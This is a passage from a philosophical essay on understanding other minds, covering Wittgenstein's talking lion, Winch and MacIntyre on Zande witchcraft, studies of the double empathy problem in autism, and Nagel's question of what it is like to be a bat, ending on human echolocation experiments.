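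Schroeder seems right about this. If Baker and Hacker are right about lions, the limit is in lions and not in us, because lions would have nothing to say that we were failing to understand. Similarly, the dog at the door has no belief about Wednesday that its owner is failing to notice.

### Years among lions

In a 1994 article, the philosopher Steven Burns accepts the supposition that a lion could talk and asks what else we must imagine. Talking is a skill, so a lion that talks must have learned to do it well or badly by the standards of other talking lions. Burns compares this skill with whistling a tune with the right expression. An expert can hear fine differences between someone who has mastered the tune and someone who merely imitates it, while a beginner may hear none. The lion would have mastered ways of expressing what matters in a life thoroughly foreign to ours. According to Burns,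 we would lack the shared practices needed to understand the lion, and building them would take years.

Burns agrees with the usual argument about the source of the difficulty but draws a weaker conclusion, because practices that would take years to build up can still be built up. A student who has spent three years with a string quartet hears things in a performance that she couldn't hear on her first day, although her ears haven't changed. Burns also compares the lion with ordinary failures of understanding between generations and between husbands and wives, such as when a man doesn't understand well enough what pregnancy is like for his wife. He regards the talking lion as the same sort of problem, many times greater.

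Burns's reading and Schroeder's are largely compatible. Both deny that the lion baffles us because its thoughts are hidden inside it. Burns better explains what we are missing. Schroeder stays closer to the text, since Wittgenstein says nothing about lions having a community or a set of skills, while his drafts do mention puzzling behaviour and the expression of what is within. The pregnancy example also conflates understanding someone's feelings with knowing what an experience is like. Years of shared practice may help an attentive husband understand his wife's worries and irritations very well without teaching him what it is like to be pregnant.

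### People who do understand lions

Some readers have complained that Wittgenstein didn't know much about animals. Schroeder cites the ethologist Marc Bekoff as an example. Sandis quotes one such reader, who says that lions communicate in their own ways and that we can learn much of what they are saying if we make an effort. The reader adds that Wittgenstein might have agreed if he had "gotten off his couch and actually watched animals".

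Sandis and Schroeder both reply that the remark isn't really about lions. Wittgenstein picked the lion because it struck him as alien, and anyone who finds lions easy to understand can substitute an animal they find strange. A postscript to his 1949 letter to Piero Sraffa supports them. In it he says that people are misled about how hard it is to understand each other because they all look so much alike. If some people looked like elephants and others like cats or fish, we wouldn't expect them to understand each other. Perhaps the lion likewise represents a person who is hard to understand, with an appearance to match.

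This answers the complaint, but if Wittgenstein chose the lion at random, his remark gives us no evidence that lions, or any other particular animals, are beyond our understanding. People who cite it against ethologists therefore get no support from it, and neither do people who cite ethologists' work to refute it.

Wittgenstein's views may even favour the ethologists. In *Listen to the Lion*, a lecture to the British Wittgenstein Society, Ground (2013) defended what he called a principle of parity. If an argument about mind and meaning is convincing for human beings, it is also convincing for animals, unless someone gives a further reason why it isn't. For example, we would say that a person who had just seen a rabbit was thinking of it. Philosophers often refuse to say this of a dog staring at the same rabbit, and Ground thinks they should give a reason. By the same principle, remark 324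 should apply to a lion with a thorn in its paw. If its pain isn't hidden from someone who sees it limp and lick the wound, then watching lions is a good way to learn about their minds.

How much understanding this gives us depends on the behaviour. Most people who watch a lioness drive a hyena away from her cubs can follow what she is doing. It is harder to understand a lion that kills cubs. Biologists know when to expect this and can explain why it spread, since lionesses come back into season sooner after losing their cubs. That explains how lions came to kill cubs, but it is not the lion's reason, at least in Schroeder's sense of a reason as something one could honestly offer to explain and justify what one did. A biologist could know all of this and still find the lion just as strange.

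### Dennett's talking lion

In *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett suggests instead that we might understand a talking lion "just fine", with the usual effort of translating between languages. But we would learn "next to nothing" about the minds of ordinary lions from talking with it, because a mind with language would be so different from theirs. Giving the lion a language might even give it a mind for the first time.

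Dennett suggests that language may change the mind much more than a printer changes a computer. A computer works just as well without a printer, though nobody can read the results. He worries that people commonly think of animal minds in roughly this way, as full of riches that animals simply can't report. We know that people everywhere have daydreams, nightmares and obsessions because they have talked about them at length. We can't talk about these things with animals, which makes the assumption tempting.

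The printer comparison describes the inner-object picture well, but Wittgenstein and Dennett both reject that picture, for different reasons. Wittgenstein thinks a full printout might leave us as puzzled as before, while Dennett thinks the machine with the printer may no longer be the one we wanted to know about. Dennett's lion also resembles Baker and Hacker's, since in both cases an animal that could talk to us would no longer be much like a lion.

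Dennett's claim that we could understand the lion "just fine" contradicts the conclusion of the usual argument, but he offers it only as a possibility and gives little support for it. It doesn't contradict Wittgenstein, because Dennett is thinking of translation. We could translate every sentence the cub-killing lion said, and even get the tone right, without being able to follow him. The visitor to the strange country is in the same position, despite having mastered its language.

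### What kind of limit the lion supports

Wittgenstein's remark does not rule out prediction. People might learn to predict what the angry man in his notes will do without being able to understand him. The remark also does not rule out knowing what a lion's experiences are like for the lion. People who cite the lion and Nagel's bat as proofs of the same conclusion are therefore mistaken about at least one of them.

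The remark concerns a limit on our ability to follow another creature, and readings differ on how firm that limit is. Only Glock's makes it permanent, and his own conditions for learning a foreign language suggest that lions are a poor example. Burns treats it as a practical limit that years of shared practice could overcome. On Baker and Hacker's reading, human beings have no limit to overcome. On Schroeder's reading, which fits the text and the drafts best, the limit is on what speech alone can achieve, because a creature can tell us everything that goes through its mind in words we understand and we may still be unable to follow it.

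This leaves open whether something other than speech would help. In the same notes Wittgenstein writes that to call someone incomprehensible means "that I cannot relate to him as to others". Sandis observes that this makes sense only if there are others whom one *can* understand. Wittgenstein's definition also makes incomprehensibility a relation between two particular parties, so a lion that baffles a philosopher may be much less baffling to the keeper who has fed it for ten years.

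## Understanding people whose practices are strange to us

Wittgenstein describes the same difficulty between human beings in remark 325, two remarks before the lion. He observes that one person can be a complete enigma to another. He thinks we learn this when we come into a strange country with entirely strange traditions, even if we have mastered its language. The usual English version of his conclusion is "We can't find our feet with them", though the German is closer to "we cannot find ourselves in them". He adds in brackets that this is not because we don't know what these people are saying to themselves. So a visitor could translate every word they spoke and know their every private thought, and still not understand them.

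The people we find strange may live close to us. Schroeder connects Wittgenstein's remark about a strange country with his note from July 1948 about people whom someone feels he will never understand. Wittgenstein's example in the note is Englishwomen, as Europeans see them, and he had by then spent most of twenty years in England. Sandis suggests that "Catholics", "nurses" or "builders" would have worked as well. Particular cases make it easier to see what a visitor is missing and whether she would have to share these people's way of life to get it.

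### Wood sold by the ground it covers

In notes published as *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*, Wittgenstein imagines people who stack timber in piles of different heights and price each pile by the area it covers. They justify this by saying that anyone who buys more wood must pay more.

Wittgenstein imagines people who price wood by the area a pile covers, whatever its height. Suppose they charge ten coins a square metre. A pile two metres long, one metre wide and one metre high covers two square metres and costs 20 coins. If the seller restacks the same logs half a metre high, they cover four square metres and cost 40. Wittgenstein thinks of doing this in front of the wood-sellers to convince them that a wider pile isn't really more wood. But they might answer that now it is a lot of wood and costs more. In that case, he writes, we would presumably say that they don't mean what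 we mean by "a lot of wood", and that they have a quite different system of payment.

Anyone with a tape measure could predict the prices of Wittgenstein's wood-sellers, who charge by the area their wood covers, but it is harder to understand how these people think. In *Wittgenstein and Logical Necessity* (1965), the philosopher Barry Stroud tries to imagine the rest of their lives. A plank standing on its edge would become more wood when someone laid it flat. A man could pick up as much wood as he could lift, drop it, and discover that he had just lifted more than he could lift. Stroud also asks whether these people would think they shrink when they stand on one foot. He concludes that we seem to understand the wood-sellers only because Wittgenstein shows us so little of them. He does not think this makes such people impossible. In his view, human beings could have counted and calculated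 differently, but we can't say in any detail what that would be like.

We could find out how strange the wood-sellers are by sending in a dealer who buys tall piles and sells the same logs spread out. If the locals call him a cheat, they know that he has added no wood, and pricing by area is just a custom, much as a market here may charge for a stall by the metre whatever the trader puts on it. But if even a carpenter with no money never thinks of buying tall piles, then the way these people build with, carry and burn wood must be strange to us too. We would then have to wonder whether "more" is the right translation of their word, or even whether they are selling anything. The visitor in remark 325 has mastered the language, but with people this strange we would doubt that anyone had.

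### Rituals and mistakes

Wittgenstein had been thinking about foreign practices since the early 1930s, when he read parts of *The Golden Bough*, James George Frazer's study of magic and religion. Frazer began with the priest-king of Nemi, near Rome, who held his office until a successor killed him. Frazer thought people followed this custom because they believed a king's soul would pass to the next king at full strength only if the old king died before growing weak.

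Wittgenstein complained that Frazer made such practices look like "pieces of stupidity", or errors that some scientific knowledge would have corrected. He compared them to kissing a picture of a loved one, which people do without expecting it to affect that person. He also pointed out that the man who sticks a knife through a picture of his enemy builds his hut out of real wood and carves his arrows with skill. If the man were simply confused about causes, we would expect the confusion to show in his building and carving too.

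The argument from carpentry is weaker than it looks, because people who build good huts can still have false beliefs about illness. A skilled bicycle mechanic, for example, may trust a useless cold remedy. Some people who stab pictures probably do expect the enemy to die, and comparing them with the lover would misdescribe them. But the comparison illustrates a useful method that Wittgenstein later recommended, "finding and inventing intermediate links", which are familiar cases that connect what we understand with what puzzles us. An outsider can look for such links without taking part in the practice, although she may pick the wrong one.

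### Witchcraft among the Azande

The British philosopher Peter Winch examined a harder case, in which people clearly did want practical results. The anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard had lived among the Azande of central Africa in the late 1920s. They blamed many misfortunes on witchcraft. To find out who was responsible, they gave poison to a chicken, asked a question, and took the answer from whether the chicken died.

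The Azande also knew about ordinary causes. When an old granary fell on people sitting in its shade, everyone knew that termites had eaten the supports. But the termites didn't explain why it fell just when those people were under it, and the Azande explained that by witchcraft.

Evans-Pritchard noticed that the Azande's beliefs about witchcraft led to a contradiction. They held that witchcraft was a substance in the body, which sons inherited from their fathers, and they sometimes looked for it in a dead man's belly. If they found it, all the men of his line should be witches, and if they didn't, none of them should be. The Azande could see the point of this reasoning but didn't accept its conclusion, and Evans-Pritchard thought they had no theoretical interest in the matter.

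In *Understanding a Primitive Society* (1964), Winch argued that the European who insists on the contradiction in Zande beliefs is the one who misunderstands. He thought the Azande used ideas about witchcraft to deal with misfortune and the resentments it stirs up, not as a theory of the world that competes with science. He also objected to Evans-Pritchard's statement that science agrees with reality and witchcraft doesn't, because he thought what counts as agreeing with reality depends on the language and practice in which the question comes up.

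The Scottish philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre published a good reply in 1967. If a Zande says there are witches and a sceptic says there are none, the sceptic must be denying what the Zande says. Otherwise "there are witches" would be a bad translation of the Zande's words. So anyone who can translate what the Azande say can also disagree with it.

MacIntyre seems right about this, so Winch can't exempt the Azande's beliefs from being wrong. But knowing that there are no witches doesn't help much in understanding people who believe in them. A missionary who is certain that witches don't exist may have no idea what to say to a man whose brother died when the granary collapsed.

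### A soul in a piece of wood

Winch and MacIntyre had already disagreed about an example from Aboriginal Australia. In a 1964 paper, MacIntyre cited early ethnographers' reports of people who each carry a stick or stone and treat it as their soul. Anyone who loses it anoints himself as the dead are anointed. MacIntyre could state the rules for using this idea of a soul, but he thought that when it came to its meaning "we confront a blank wall". In other words, he could predict that a man who had lost his stick would anoint himself, but he couldn't make sense of the man's doing so.

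Winch gives the example of a lover who carries a lock of the beloved's hair in a locket. If he loses the locket, he may feel guilty and ask for forgiveness, and nobody would call him irrational. Burns, whose reading of the lion also stresses practices that take years to build up, uses the example of an heirloom engagement ring. The person who loses it may be mortified, even though she never confused the ring with her marriage.

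Comparing the man who lost his stick to someone who has lost a ring helps only in part, because she wouldn't prepare herself for burial. To make sense of that, we would need a further comparison, perhaps with a disgraced man who says his life is over and means it. We could also be wrong about both comparisons. We can find out by responding to the man who lost his stick as they suggest, by consoling him or helping him look for it, and seeing whether he and his neighbours treat this as sensible.

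### Whether an outsider must join

Winch's earlier book, *The Idea of a Social Science* (1958), contains his best statement of what an investigator needs. He thinks she should understand the people she studies as an engineer understands his colleagues, rather than as he understands machines. In Winch's view, a historian of religion must have some religious feeling, or she can't tell what matters in the movement she is describing.

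Someone studying an unfamiliar practice may use concepts that its participants lack, as long as she can connect them with the participants' own concepts. Economists speak of "liquidity preference", roughly the wish to hold cash instead of investing it. Few shopkeepers use the term, but nobody could understand it without knowing what shopkeepers know about money and risk.

In the 1964 paper, Winch added that seriously studying another way of life means extending one's own. The investigator may have to learn a new way in which a practice can have a point, and shouldn't just sort the Azande's practices into "science" and "superstition". He suggested starting from birth, death and sexual relations, which every human society has to deal with somehow.

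None of this amounts to living as the Azande do. Evans-Pritchard came fairly close. He kept a supply of the oracle's poison, ran his household by its answers, and reported that this worked as well as any other method he knew, but he still didn't believe in witches. Winch had never lived among the Azande, but he thought he could correct Evans-Pritchard's understanding of them by working from Evans-Pritchard's own book. If he was right even once, an outsider can come to understand a practice from a good description, provided his own life contains something to compare it with. Years of fieldwork probably help most when the description lacks detail.

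MacIntyre thought that understanding a belief sometimes requires *not* sharing it. If a set of ideas is incoherent, one has to see the incoherence to explain how people live with it, and a believer may be badly placed to see it. Following the believers' thinking and explaining their beliefs may therefore require different points of view, and a good anthropologist probably moves between them.

### Languages nobody could translate

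MacIntyre's reply to Winch depends on whether we can translate what the Azande say. The American philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that translation could never fail completely.

Davidson gives the example of a ketch and a yawl, which both have two masts but differ in where the smaller one stands. Suppose a ketch sails past and your companion says, "Look at that handsome yawl." He may have misjudged the position of the mast, or he may use "yawl" for what you call a ketch. If his eyesight is good and he knows boats, you will probably decide that he uses the word differently. To work out what he means, you assume that he is right about most of what he can see.

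An interpreter of a completely unknown language doesn't know what any of its sentences mean, and until she does she can't find out what the speakers believe. Davidson argued that she can start only by supposing that most of their beliefs are true, as she herself sees it. If that works, she has begun to translate, but if it fails everywhere, she has no reason to think that the noises express beliefs, and so no reason to call them a language. It follows that nobody could have good evidence that something was a language if they were wholly unable to translate it.

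We use the same method on the wood-sellers when we take "a lot of wood" to mean wood that covers a lot of ground. This reading makes what they say true, but it doesn't help us see why they charge for wood by the area it covers.

Davidson drew the stronger conclusion that the idea of a language we could never understand makes no sense. For this he needs the principle that nothing is a language unless we could recognise it as one, which is close to the principle Schroeder needed against Glock's growling lions. In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Nagel attacked Davidson's argument with an example. People who stay at a mental age of nine all their lives cannot understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. Suppose everyone were like this. They could talk and know a good deal about the world, but they would be unable to conceive of some truths. If a philosopher among them argued that there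 could be no such truths because nobody could express them, he would be wrong. Nagel thinks we may well be in the same position, whether or not any cleverer beings exist.

Nagel is right that there may be more to understand than we are able to. But in his example, understanding fails only partly. If the nine-year-olds he describes lived alongside physicists, they could understand a physicist who asked for the salt, so they would have plenty of evidence that physicists speak a language. They would also have some evidence that the equations mean something, because they could see one physicist write a page of symbols and another, a hundred miles away, use it to build a radio that works. So we can have good reason to think that something is meaningful without being able to translate it, at least when the people who produce it are intelligible in other ways.

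Neither argument helps the visitor in remark 325 much. Davidson shows at most that if she can tell that people are talking, she can start to translate what they say. She has already finished translating and still doesn't understand the people.

### Autism and the double empathy problem

In all these cases, we have to rely on someone's judgement about whether the outsider has understood. But psychologists can measure how well autistic and non-autistic people understand each other. The two groups often grow up in the same neighbourhoods and speak the same language, but many people in each report finding the other hard to understand.

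The official diagnostic criteria for autism describe a lasting impairment of social communication in the autistic person. The British sociologist Damian Milton, who is autistic, rejects this view in *On the ontological status of autism* (2012). Milton describes a "double empathy problem", a breakdown in understanding between two people with different outlooks that belongs to neither alone. Milton thinks that non-autistic people find it more jarring because it happens to them less often, and that many autistic people understand non-autistic society better than non-autistic people understand them, since they have to live in it.

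The philosopher Robert Chapman connects this idea with Wittgenstein. In a lecture, *The Autistic Mind*, Chapman (2018) described a young girl whom adults scolded for not thanking her hosts for her food. She was still worrying about whether soup counts as food. The adults took the missing thanks for rudeness, so they understood her no better than she understood them.

In *Autism as a Form of Life*, Chapman (2019) concludes that autistic people may have a different form of life, rather than having failed to enter the usual one. The evidence includes customs such as waving instead of clapping, and words such as "stimming", for repetitive movements that many autistic people find soothing. Chapman also reinterprets the liking for rules and systems, which psychologists often treat as basic to autism, as a reaction to the anxiety of growing up as a minority within someone else's form of life.

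Richard Gipps, a clinical psychologist and philosopher who reported on the lecture, was not fully convinced. He wondered whether waving is really a different practice or only a quieter way of applauding. Given how loosely Wittgenstein used "form of life", that question may have no general answer. Gipps also raised a question that people could investigate. When a non-autistic person joins an autistic online forum without knowing its conventions, does she stay as confused there as an autistic person does among non-autistic people, or does she soon learn the conventions?

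### A story passed along a chain

If Milton is right, autistic people should communicate well with each other, as should non-autistic people, while mixed pairs should have trouble. If the difficulty lies in autistic people themselves, autistic pairs should do worst. Crompton, Ropar and colleagues (2020), in *Autistic peer-to-peer information transfer is highly effective*, tested these predictions with a version of the children's game of whispers. They put 72 adults into nine chains of eight. Three chains were autistic, three were non-autistic, and three alternated between the two. A researcher told the first person in each chain a story with 30 details about a bear's surreal adventure, and each person retold it to the next.

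On average, people in the non-autistic chains passed on 12.4 details and people in the autistic chains 13.0, which is no real difference. People in the mixed chains passed on only 8.9. Milton's view predicts this pattern.

The paper describes the mixed chains as losing details faster, but its regression figures suggest that after the first person, they lost details more slowly than the non-autistic chains. By those estimates, the first person in a mixed chain was about five and a half details behind the first person in a non-autistic chain, and by the eighth person the gap had shrunk to one and a half. Much of the loss therefore came at the first retelling. The first speaker in a mixed chain was always non-autistic and knew that the listener was autistic. Crompton and colleagues suggest that these speakers may have been anxious, or may have simplified the story to be helpful. There were only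 three of them, and nobody later in the chain could pass on what they had left out. When the researchers scored everyone against the first person's version instead of the original, the mixed chains still did worst, with 52% compared with 59% for the non-autistic chains and 64% for the autistic ones.

*Information transfer within and between autistic and non-autistic people* (Crompton, Foster and colleagues, 2025), the larger study, did not find the same thing. It tested 311 adults in Edinburgh, Nottingham and Dallas, in autistic, non-autistic and mixed chains of six. Each chain passed on a fictional story and a factual passage, and the mixed chains did no worse than the others on either. The analysis favoured a model that ignored the type of chain, by about 8 to 1 for the story and 125 to 1 for the factual passage. The autistic chains did lose details of the story slightly faster than the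 non-autistic ones, which nobody had predicted.

The 2025 result is the better guide, because the study was four times as large and its analysis allowed for how people in the same chain affect each other's results. It fits neither simple account. Autistic adults passed information to each other about as well as non-autistic adults did, which counts against the idea that autism makes people poor communicators in general. But mixing the groups did no measurable harm. The researchers suggest that differences of age, gender and ethnicity in their more varied sample may have hidden an effect of autism.

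### Feeling at ease

In both studies, people also rated their rapport with their neighbours in the chain, meaning how easy, enjoyable, successful, friendly and awkward the exchange had been. These ratings differed from the retelling scores. In the first study, rapport was higher in the non-autistic chains than in the mixed ones. It was also higher in the autistic chains than in the mixed ones, but only when people rated the person who had told them the story.

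In 2025 the non-autistic chains again had the highest rapport. On a scale that ran to 500, storytellers in those chains rated rapport about 36 points higher than storytellers in mixed chains and 33 points higher than those in autistic chains. For listeners the differences were about 22 and 21 points, though the 21-point difference fell just short of statistical significance. Rapport in the autistic and mixed chains was therefore almost the same, which doesn't fit Milton's prediction or the many interviews in which autistic people describe feeling more comfortable with each other. Half the participants knew whether the others in their chain were autistic, and they tended to report more rapport than those who didn't know.

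In the 2025 study, people in mixed chains of autistic and non-autistic participants passed on information as well as people in non-autistic chains did, but enjoyed it less. People can accurately retell a story to someone they feel awkward with, and this takes much less than understanding that person. Rapport is closer to what Wittgenstein meant by being able to relate to someone as one does to others, though people can also feel at ease with someone they have badly misunderstood.

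### Guessing thoughts and taking turns

In *Inferring Thoughts by and of Individuals With and Without Autism*, De Laet, Nijhof and Wiersema (2026) tested whether autistic people are better at reading each other's minds. They filmed five pairs of strangers, each with one autistic and one non-autistic person, and asked them afterwards what they had been thinking. Another 106 adults watched the films and guessed the thoughts. Autistic viewers were no better at guessing the thoughts of autistic people than those of non-autistic people, and they were less accurate overall than non-autistic viewers. Both groups found the autistic people harder to read but guessed their thoughts no less accurately.

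This is more of a difficulty for the double empathy hypothesis if the hypothesis is about guessing thoughts than if it is about following, because the task measures whether viewers know what people are saying to themselves, which Wittgenstein set aside in remark 325. The adults at the soup dinner could have known the girl's thought word for word and still not seen why it mattered so much to her.

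The studies measure such different things partly because the hypothesis is vague. Livingston, Hargitai and Shah (2024), in *The double empathy problem*, argue that psychologists have defined it poorly and confused it with other ideas. Bollen and van Grunsven (2025), in *In Defense of the Double Empathy Problem Hypothesis*, reply that the rival view is no better defined, since a review of autism research found 31 conceptions of empathy. They also point out that autistic people grow up learning non-autistic manners and often hide their own, so two autistic strangers in a laboratory may not behave as they would among friends. That is plausible, but it could be used to explain away any result that counts against the hypothesis. To use it fairly, researchers would have to measure how much participants were hiding their own manners, as Crompton and colleagues recommend.

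Conversation probably shows better than retelling or guessing whether people follow each other. *Turn-Taking Transitions in Conversations Among Autistic–Autistic, Non-Autistic–Non-Autistic, and Mixed-Neurotype Adult Pairs* reports that autistic pairs more often switched speakers without a gap, while mixed pairs left longer gaps and talked over each other less. The researchers take this as support for Milton. The longer gaps could also come from politeness between strangers who sense that they are different, in which case they should shrink as the two get to know each other. Recording the same mixed pairs over several months would show whether they do and help answer Gipps's question about the newcomer to the forum.

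## Nagel's bat and the argument from experience

Two people who struggle to talk to each other usually still see colours, hear voices and feel toothache in much the same way. Nagel was interested in a creature whose senses differ from ours. In the early 1970s he had a country house in Pennsylvania where bats nested in the woodwork. They came out at dusk to hunt, and occasionally one strayed indoors. In the preface to the 2024 edition of his essay, Nagel calls these encounters alarming for him and, he supposes, for the bat.

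Nagel holds that a creature has conscious experience if there is something it is like to be that creature. The *subjective character* of an experience, in his terms, is what it is like for the one who has it. When he asks what it is like to be a bat, he is asking how it is for the bat, not what being a bat resembles.

Bats suited his purpose because they are mammals, so few people doubt that they have experiences, as some do with wasps or flounders. But most bats find their way mainly by sonar, or *echolocation*. They send out rapid, high-pitched shrieks and use the echoes to tell the distance, size, shape and movement of things around them. Nagel's argument runs as follows:

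1. Bats have experiences, so there is something it is like to be a bat.
2. Bat sonar does not work like any human sense, and we have no reason to think it feels like anything we can experience or imagine.
3. We can imagine an experience only by using material from our own experience.
4. We cannot get from that material to the experience of sonar by adding to it, taking parts away, or changing and recombining the parts.
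5. So we can form no more than a schematic conception of what it is like to be a bat.

We can imagine some things we have not experienced. Someone who has seen horses and horns can imagine a unicorn, and someone who has had mild headaches can probably imagine a worse one. But a person who had never tasted anything sour could not work out how a lemon tastes by combining memories of sweetness and salt. Nagel thinks we are similarly unable to imagine what it is like to perceive by sonar. He tries imagining that he has webbed arms, sees badly, catches insects in his mouth and spends the day hanging upside down in an attic. As far as he can imagine this, it tells him only what it would be like for *him* to behave like a bat. Similarly, a forty-year-old man who tries to imagine being five may only picture himself, still forty, in a child's classroom.

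Nagel reports that the resources of his own mind are inadequate, but he doesn't prove that no combination of imagined changes to his experience would work. In a footnote, he allows that it might be easier than he supposes to imagine the experience of another species.

Nagel calls a conception schematic if it covers only general types of experience. We can say that bats use sonar to perceive things in front of them in three dimensions, and that they feel some kind of pain, fear, hunger and lust. Nagel thinks each of these experiences also has a specific character that we can't conceive. We are a little like someone who has read that a wine is dry, red and Portuguese but has never drunk wine.

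### What Nagel allows

When Nagel supposed that the bat in his house was alarmed, he was using a schematic conception, and it worked quite well. Someone who opens a window for a frightened bat understands the animal to some extent, without knowing what the room is like for a creature that perceives it by echoes. Nagel's argument is compatible with this partial understanding, and with predicting where the bat will fly.

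Nagel also sets no limit on what scientists can find out about a bat's brain, because they can study it without imagining what sonar is like for the bat. He suggests that Martians could even understand human brains better than human scientists do.

Nagel also denies that experiences are private to individuals, since many creatures can share a point of view. He adds that even people understand each other's experiences only partly, and that someone who can roughly adopt a point of view will have a rough conception of the experiences that go with it. On his view, then, how well we can understand a bat's experience is a matter of degree.

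Nagel also uses his Martians to answer people who doubt that there could be facts we can't conceive. Suppose Martians study human beings and can ascribe to us only very general states, such as perception and appetite. They would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing more precise that it is like to be human, and we know this because we know what it is like. We would make the same mistake if we denied that a bat's experience has a precise character just because we can't conceive it. This seems right, but it only removes a reason for doubt, and a bat's experience might still be much less detailed than ours.

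In *Do Bats Know What it is Like to be Human?*, the British philosopher Colin McGinn argues that bats do know, because they have all our senses and one that we lack. He assumes that sharing an experience is enough for knowing what it is like for someone else, which Nagel never claims. A bat would presumably need some idea of people, as well as eyes, to know what a sunset is like for a person. Human experience also includes embarrassment and boredom in meetings, which require more than the right senses.

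### The mind-body problem

In the 2024 preface, Nagel describes the point about the bat as a "subsidiary step". His main conclusion concerns the mind-body problem of how conscious experience relates to the brain.

Scientists explained lightning as an electrical discharge by setting aside how it looks to people, so even a Martian who couldn't see could understand the explanation. Nagel thinks that science generally gets closer to what a thing really is by depending less on any one creature's point of view. He doubts that this can work for experience, because what an experience is like for its subject is what needs explaining, and if we set that aside, we seem to lose the experience itself.

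Nagel thinks we don't yet understand how *physicalism*, the view that everything is physical, could be true, but he doesn't conclude that it is false. An early Greek philosopher would similarly not have understood the claim that matter is energy. We can have evidence for something we don't understand. Suppose someone who knows nothing about metamorphosis locks a caterpillar in a safe and finds a butterfly there weeks later. He has reason to believe that the butterfly was once the caterpillar, but no idea how it changed.

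The conclusion about bats doesn't depend on the one about physicalism. A physicalist can agree that people can't imagine sonar, since a human brain may have limits like any other physical thing. And learning to imagine sonar would not solve the mind-body problem, because the problem also arises for sight, and we already know what it is like to see.

In the preface to the 2024 book, Nagel says that science should expand to include consciousness. He rejects the view, which some readers have attributed to him, that science can't deal with it at all. He had already proposed in 1974 an "objective phenomenology", which would describe experiences to beings who can't have them. In the book's second essay, he speculates that a conscious state and its brain state are two aspects of one thing, for which we have no concept yet.

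Nagel's interest in bats may also have encouraged research on animal minds. In 1973 and 1974 he had long conversations with Donald Griffin, the zoologist who discovered echolocation in bats. Griffin came to think that biologists were neglecting animal consciousness, and wrote *The Question of Animal Awareness* about it.

### Whether the question makes sense

Hacker (2002), in *Is There Anything it is Like to be a Bat?*, rejects the argument's opening claim. He thinks "there is something it is like to be a bat" is a badly formed sentence, and that philosophers have built a mystery on it.

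Hacker points out that "What was it like?" ordinarily asks about someone's attitude to an experience, such as whether they found it delightful, dull or frightening. But many experiences prompt no attitude. A man walking down the street sees a lamp post and then a postbox. These are different experiences because he sees different things, but Hacker denies that either has a special feel. Two different experiences can also have the same feel in his sense, since someone may find the smells of roses and lilac equally delightful.

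Hacker also objects to asking what it is like *for a bat* to be a bat. We can ask what it is like for a woman to be a soldier, because men are soldiers too and because she might have been something else. But only a bat can be a bat, and it can't be anything else, so the words "for a bat" add nothing. If the question means anything, Hacker thinks, it is about what a bat's life is like. To answer that, we need only be well informed about how bats live, and we don't have to resemble them.

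Hacker is in a small minority: according to Dupré, in *Hard and Easy Questions about Consciousness*, philosophers now almost universally accept that there is something it is like to be a bat. Their agreement doesn't make the phrase good English, but everyday speech provides a better reply to him. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, imagines someone who sees red for the first time and says she had always wondered what it was like. She would have gone on wondering even if a friend had told her beforehand that it was quite pleasant, so she wasn't wondering about anyone's attitude to it.

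We can also put Nagel's point in terms that Hacker accepts. Hacker agrees that experiences differ by the sense involved as well as by their objects, so a person seeing a moth has a different experience from a bat locating the same moth by sonar. Following Wittgenstein, Hacker says that we can show how we see an apple's colour by pointing to a red sample, but can't point inwardly to the seeing itself. A man blind from birth can't use the sample, however much he knows about the lives of people who see. So even if Hacker is right that experiences have no inner qualities to point to, a limit very like Nagel's would remain.

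### Whether bats have a point of view

In *What is it Like to Be Boring and Myopic?*, the philosopher Kathleen Akins (1993) looked for an answer to Nagel's question in research on bats' brains. She concluded that a bat may have no point of view at all, in which case we would not be missing anything about its experience.

Allen-Hermanson sets out Akins's argument in detail in *Strong Neurophilosophy and the Matter of Bat Consciousness*. Akins imagines a tiny pilot inside the bat, called the wingflapper, who flies it by watching a panel of dials. The dials show things like a moth's distance and direction and the bat's own speed. Each dial corresponds to a real region of the bat's auditory cortex, the part of the brain that processes sound.

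Akins then argues that the bat doesn't need a pilot. A fairly simple control system could turn the readings straight into movements, such as a sharp upward turn when something large looms ahead. Bats also hunt in a set sequence of stages, and they seem to drop information that the next stage doesn't need. If a bat never combines the readings into a picture of the objects around it, Akins suggests, there is no world for it to have a point of view on. She offers this as a reasonable interpretation and doesn't claim to have settled whether bats are conscious.

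Allen-Hermanson replies that bats behave more flexibly than this. When a moth dodges at the last moment, the bat continues the attack or goes back one stage, apparently because it remembers what it was chasing, whereas some snakes start the search over when their prey gets away. Bats can also tell kinds of tree apart by their echoes. When experimenters put an obstacle in a flight corridor, bats changed their flight paths and calls, then gradually stopped reacting, presumably because they had learned where the obstacle was.

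Bats can also see. In one experiment, researchers partly deafened little brown bats, and the bats still avoided two-millimetre-thick strings in dim light. So even if a bat's sonar worked without consciousness, the bat could have a point of view through its sight.

These studies are good evidence that bats keep track of objects, but weaker evidence that bats have experiences, because a machine can also keep track of objects. As Allen-Hermanson reads her, Akins assumes that a creature is conscious if it forms unified representations of the world and can use them for many purposes. Allen-Hermanson also finds this plausible, but it is a philosophical theory that did not come from studying bats.

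Nagel's only reason for thinking that bats have experiences is that they are mammals, like mice and whales. That isn't a proof, but Akins's argument does little to weaken it. If she were right about bats, Nagel could make the same argument about dolphins, which also use sonar.

### People who use echoes

Many blind people tap a cane or click with their mouths and use the echoes to avoid obstacles, and some ride bicycles this way. Nagel wrote that bat sonar is "not similar in its operation to any sense that we possess", but he mentions blind people's sonar in a footnote. He suggests there that someone who knew what this was like might be able, by extension, to imagine roughly what a bat's sonar is like.

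Schwitzgebel and Gordon's *Human Echolocation* describes experiments from 1944 to 2007 showing that sighted people can also use echoes. In the earliest, Michael Supa and colleagues asked blind people and blindfolded sighted people to walk towards a large board, signal when they first noticed it, and then get as close as they could without touching it. The blind participants noticed the board from several feet away and stopped within inches of it. After about thirty trials, the sighted participants were similarly accurate. The researchers then reduced what people could hear, first by having them walk in socks, then by giving them earplugs, and finally by playing noise into their ears. Performance got worse at each stage, and with the noise everyone walked into the board every time.

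Later researchers tested finer judgements. In 1982 Steven Hausfeld and colleagues held shapes 25 centimetres from the faces of blindfolded sighted people. After brief training, the participants could tell circles, triangles and squares apart better than chance, though not reliably. In 2000 Lawrence Rosenblum and colleagues found that sighted people could roughly judge the distance to a wall three to twelve feet away by repeatedly saying "hello".

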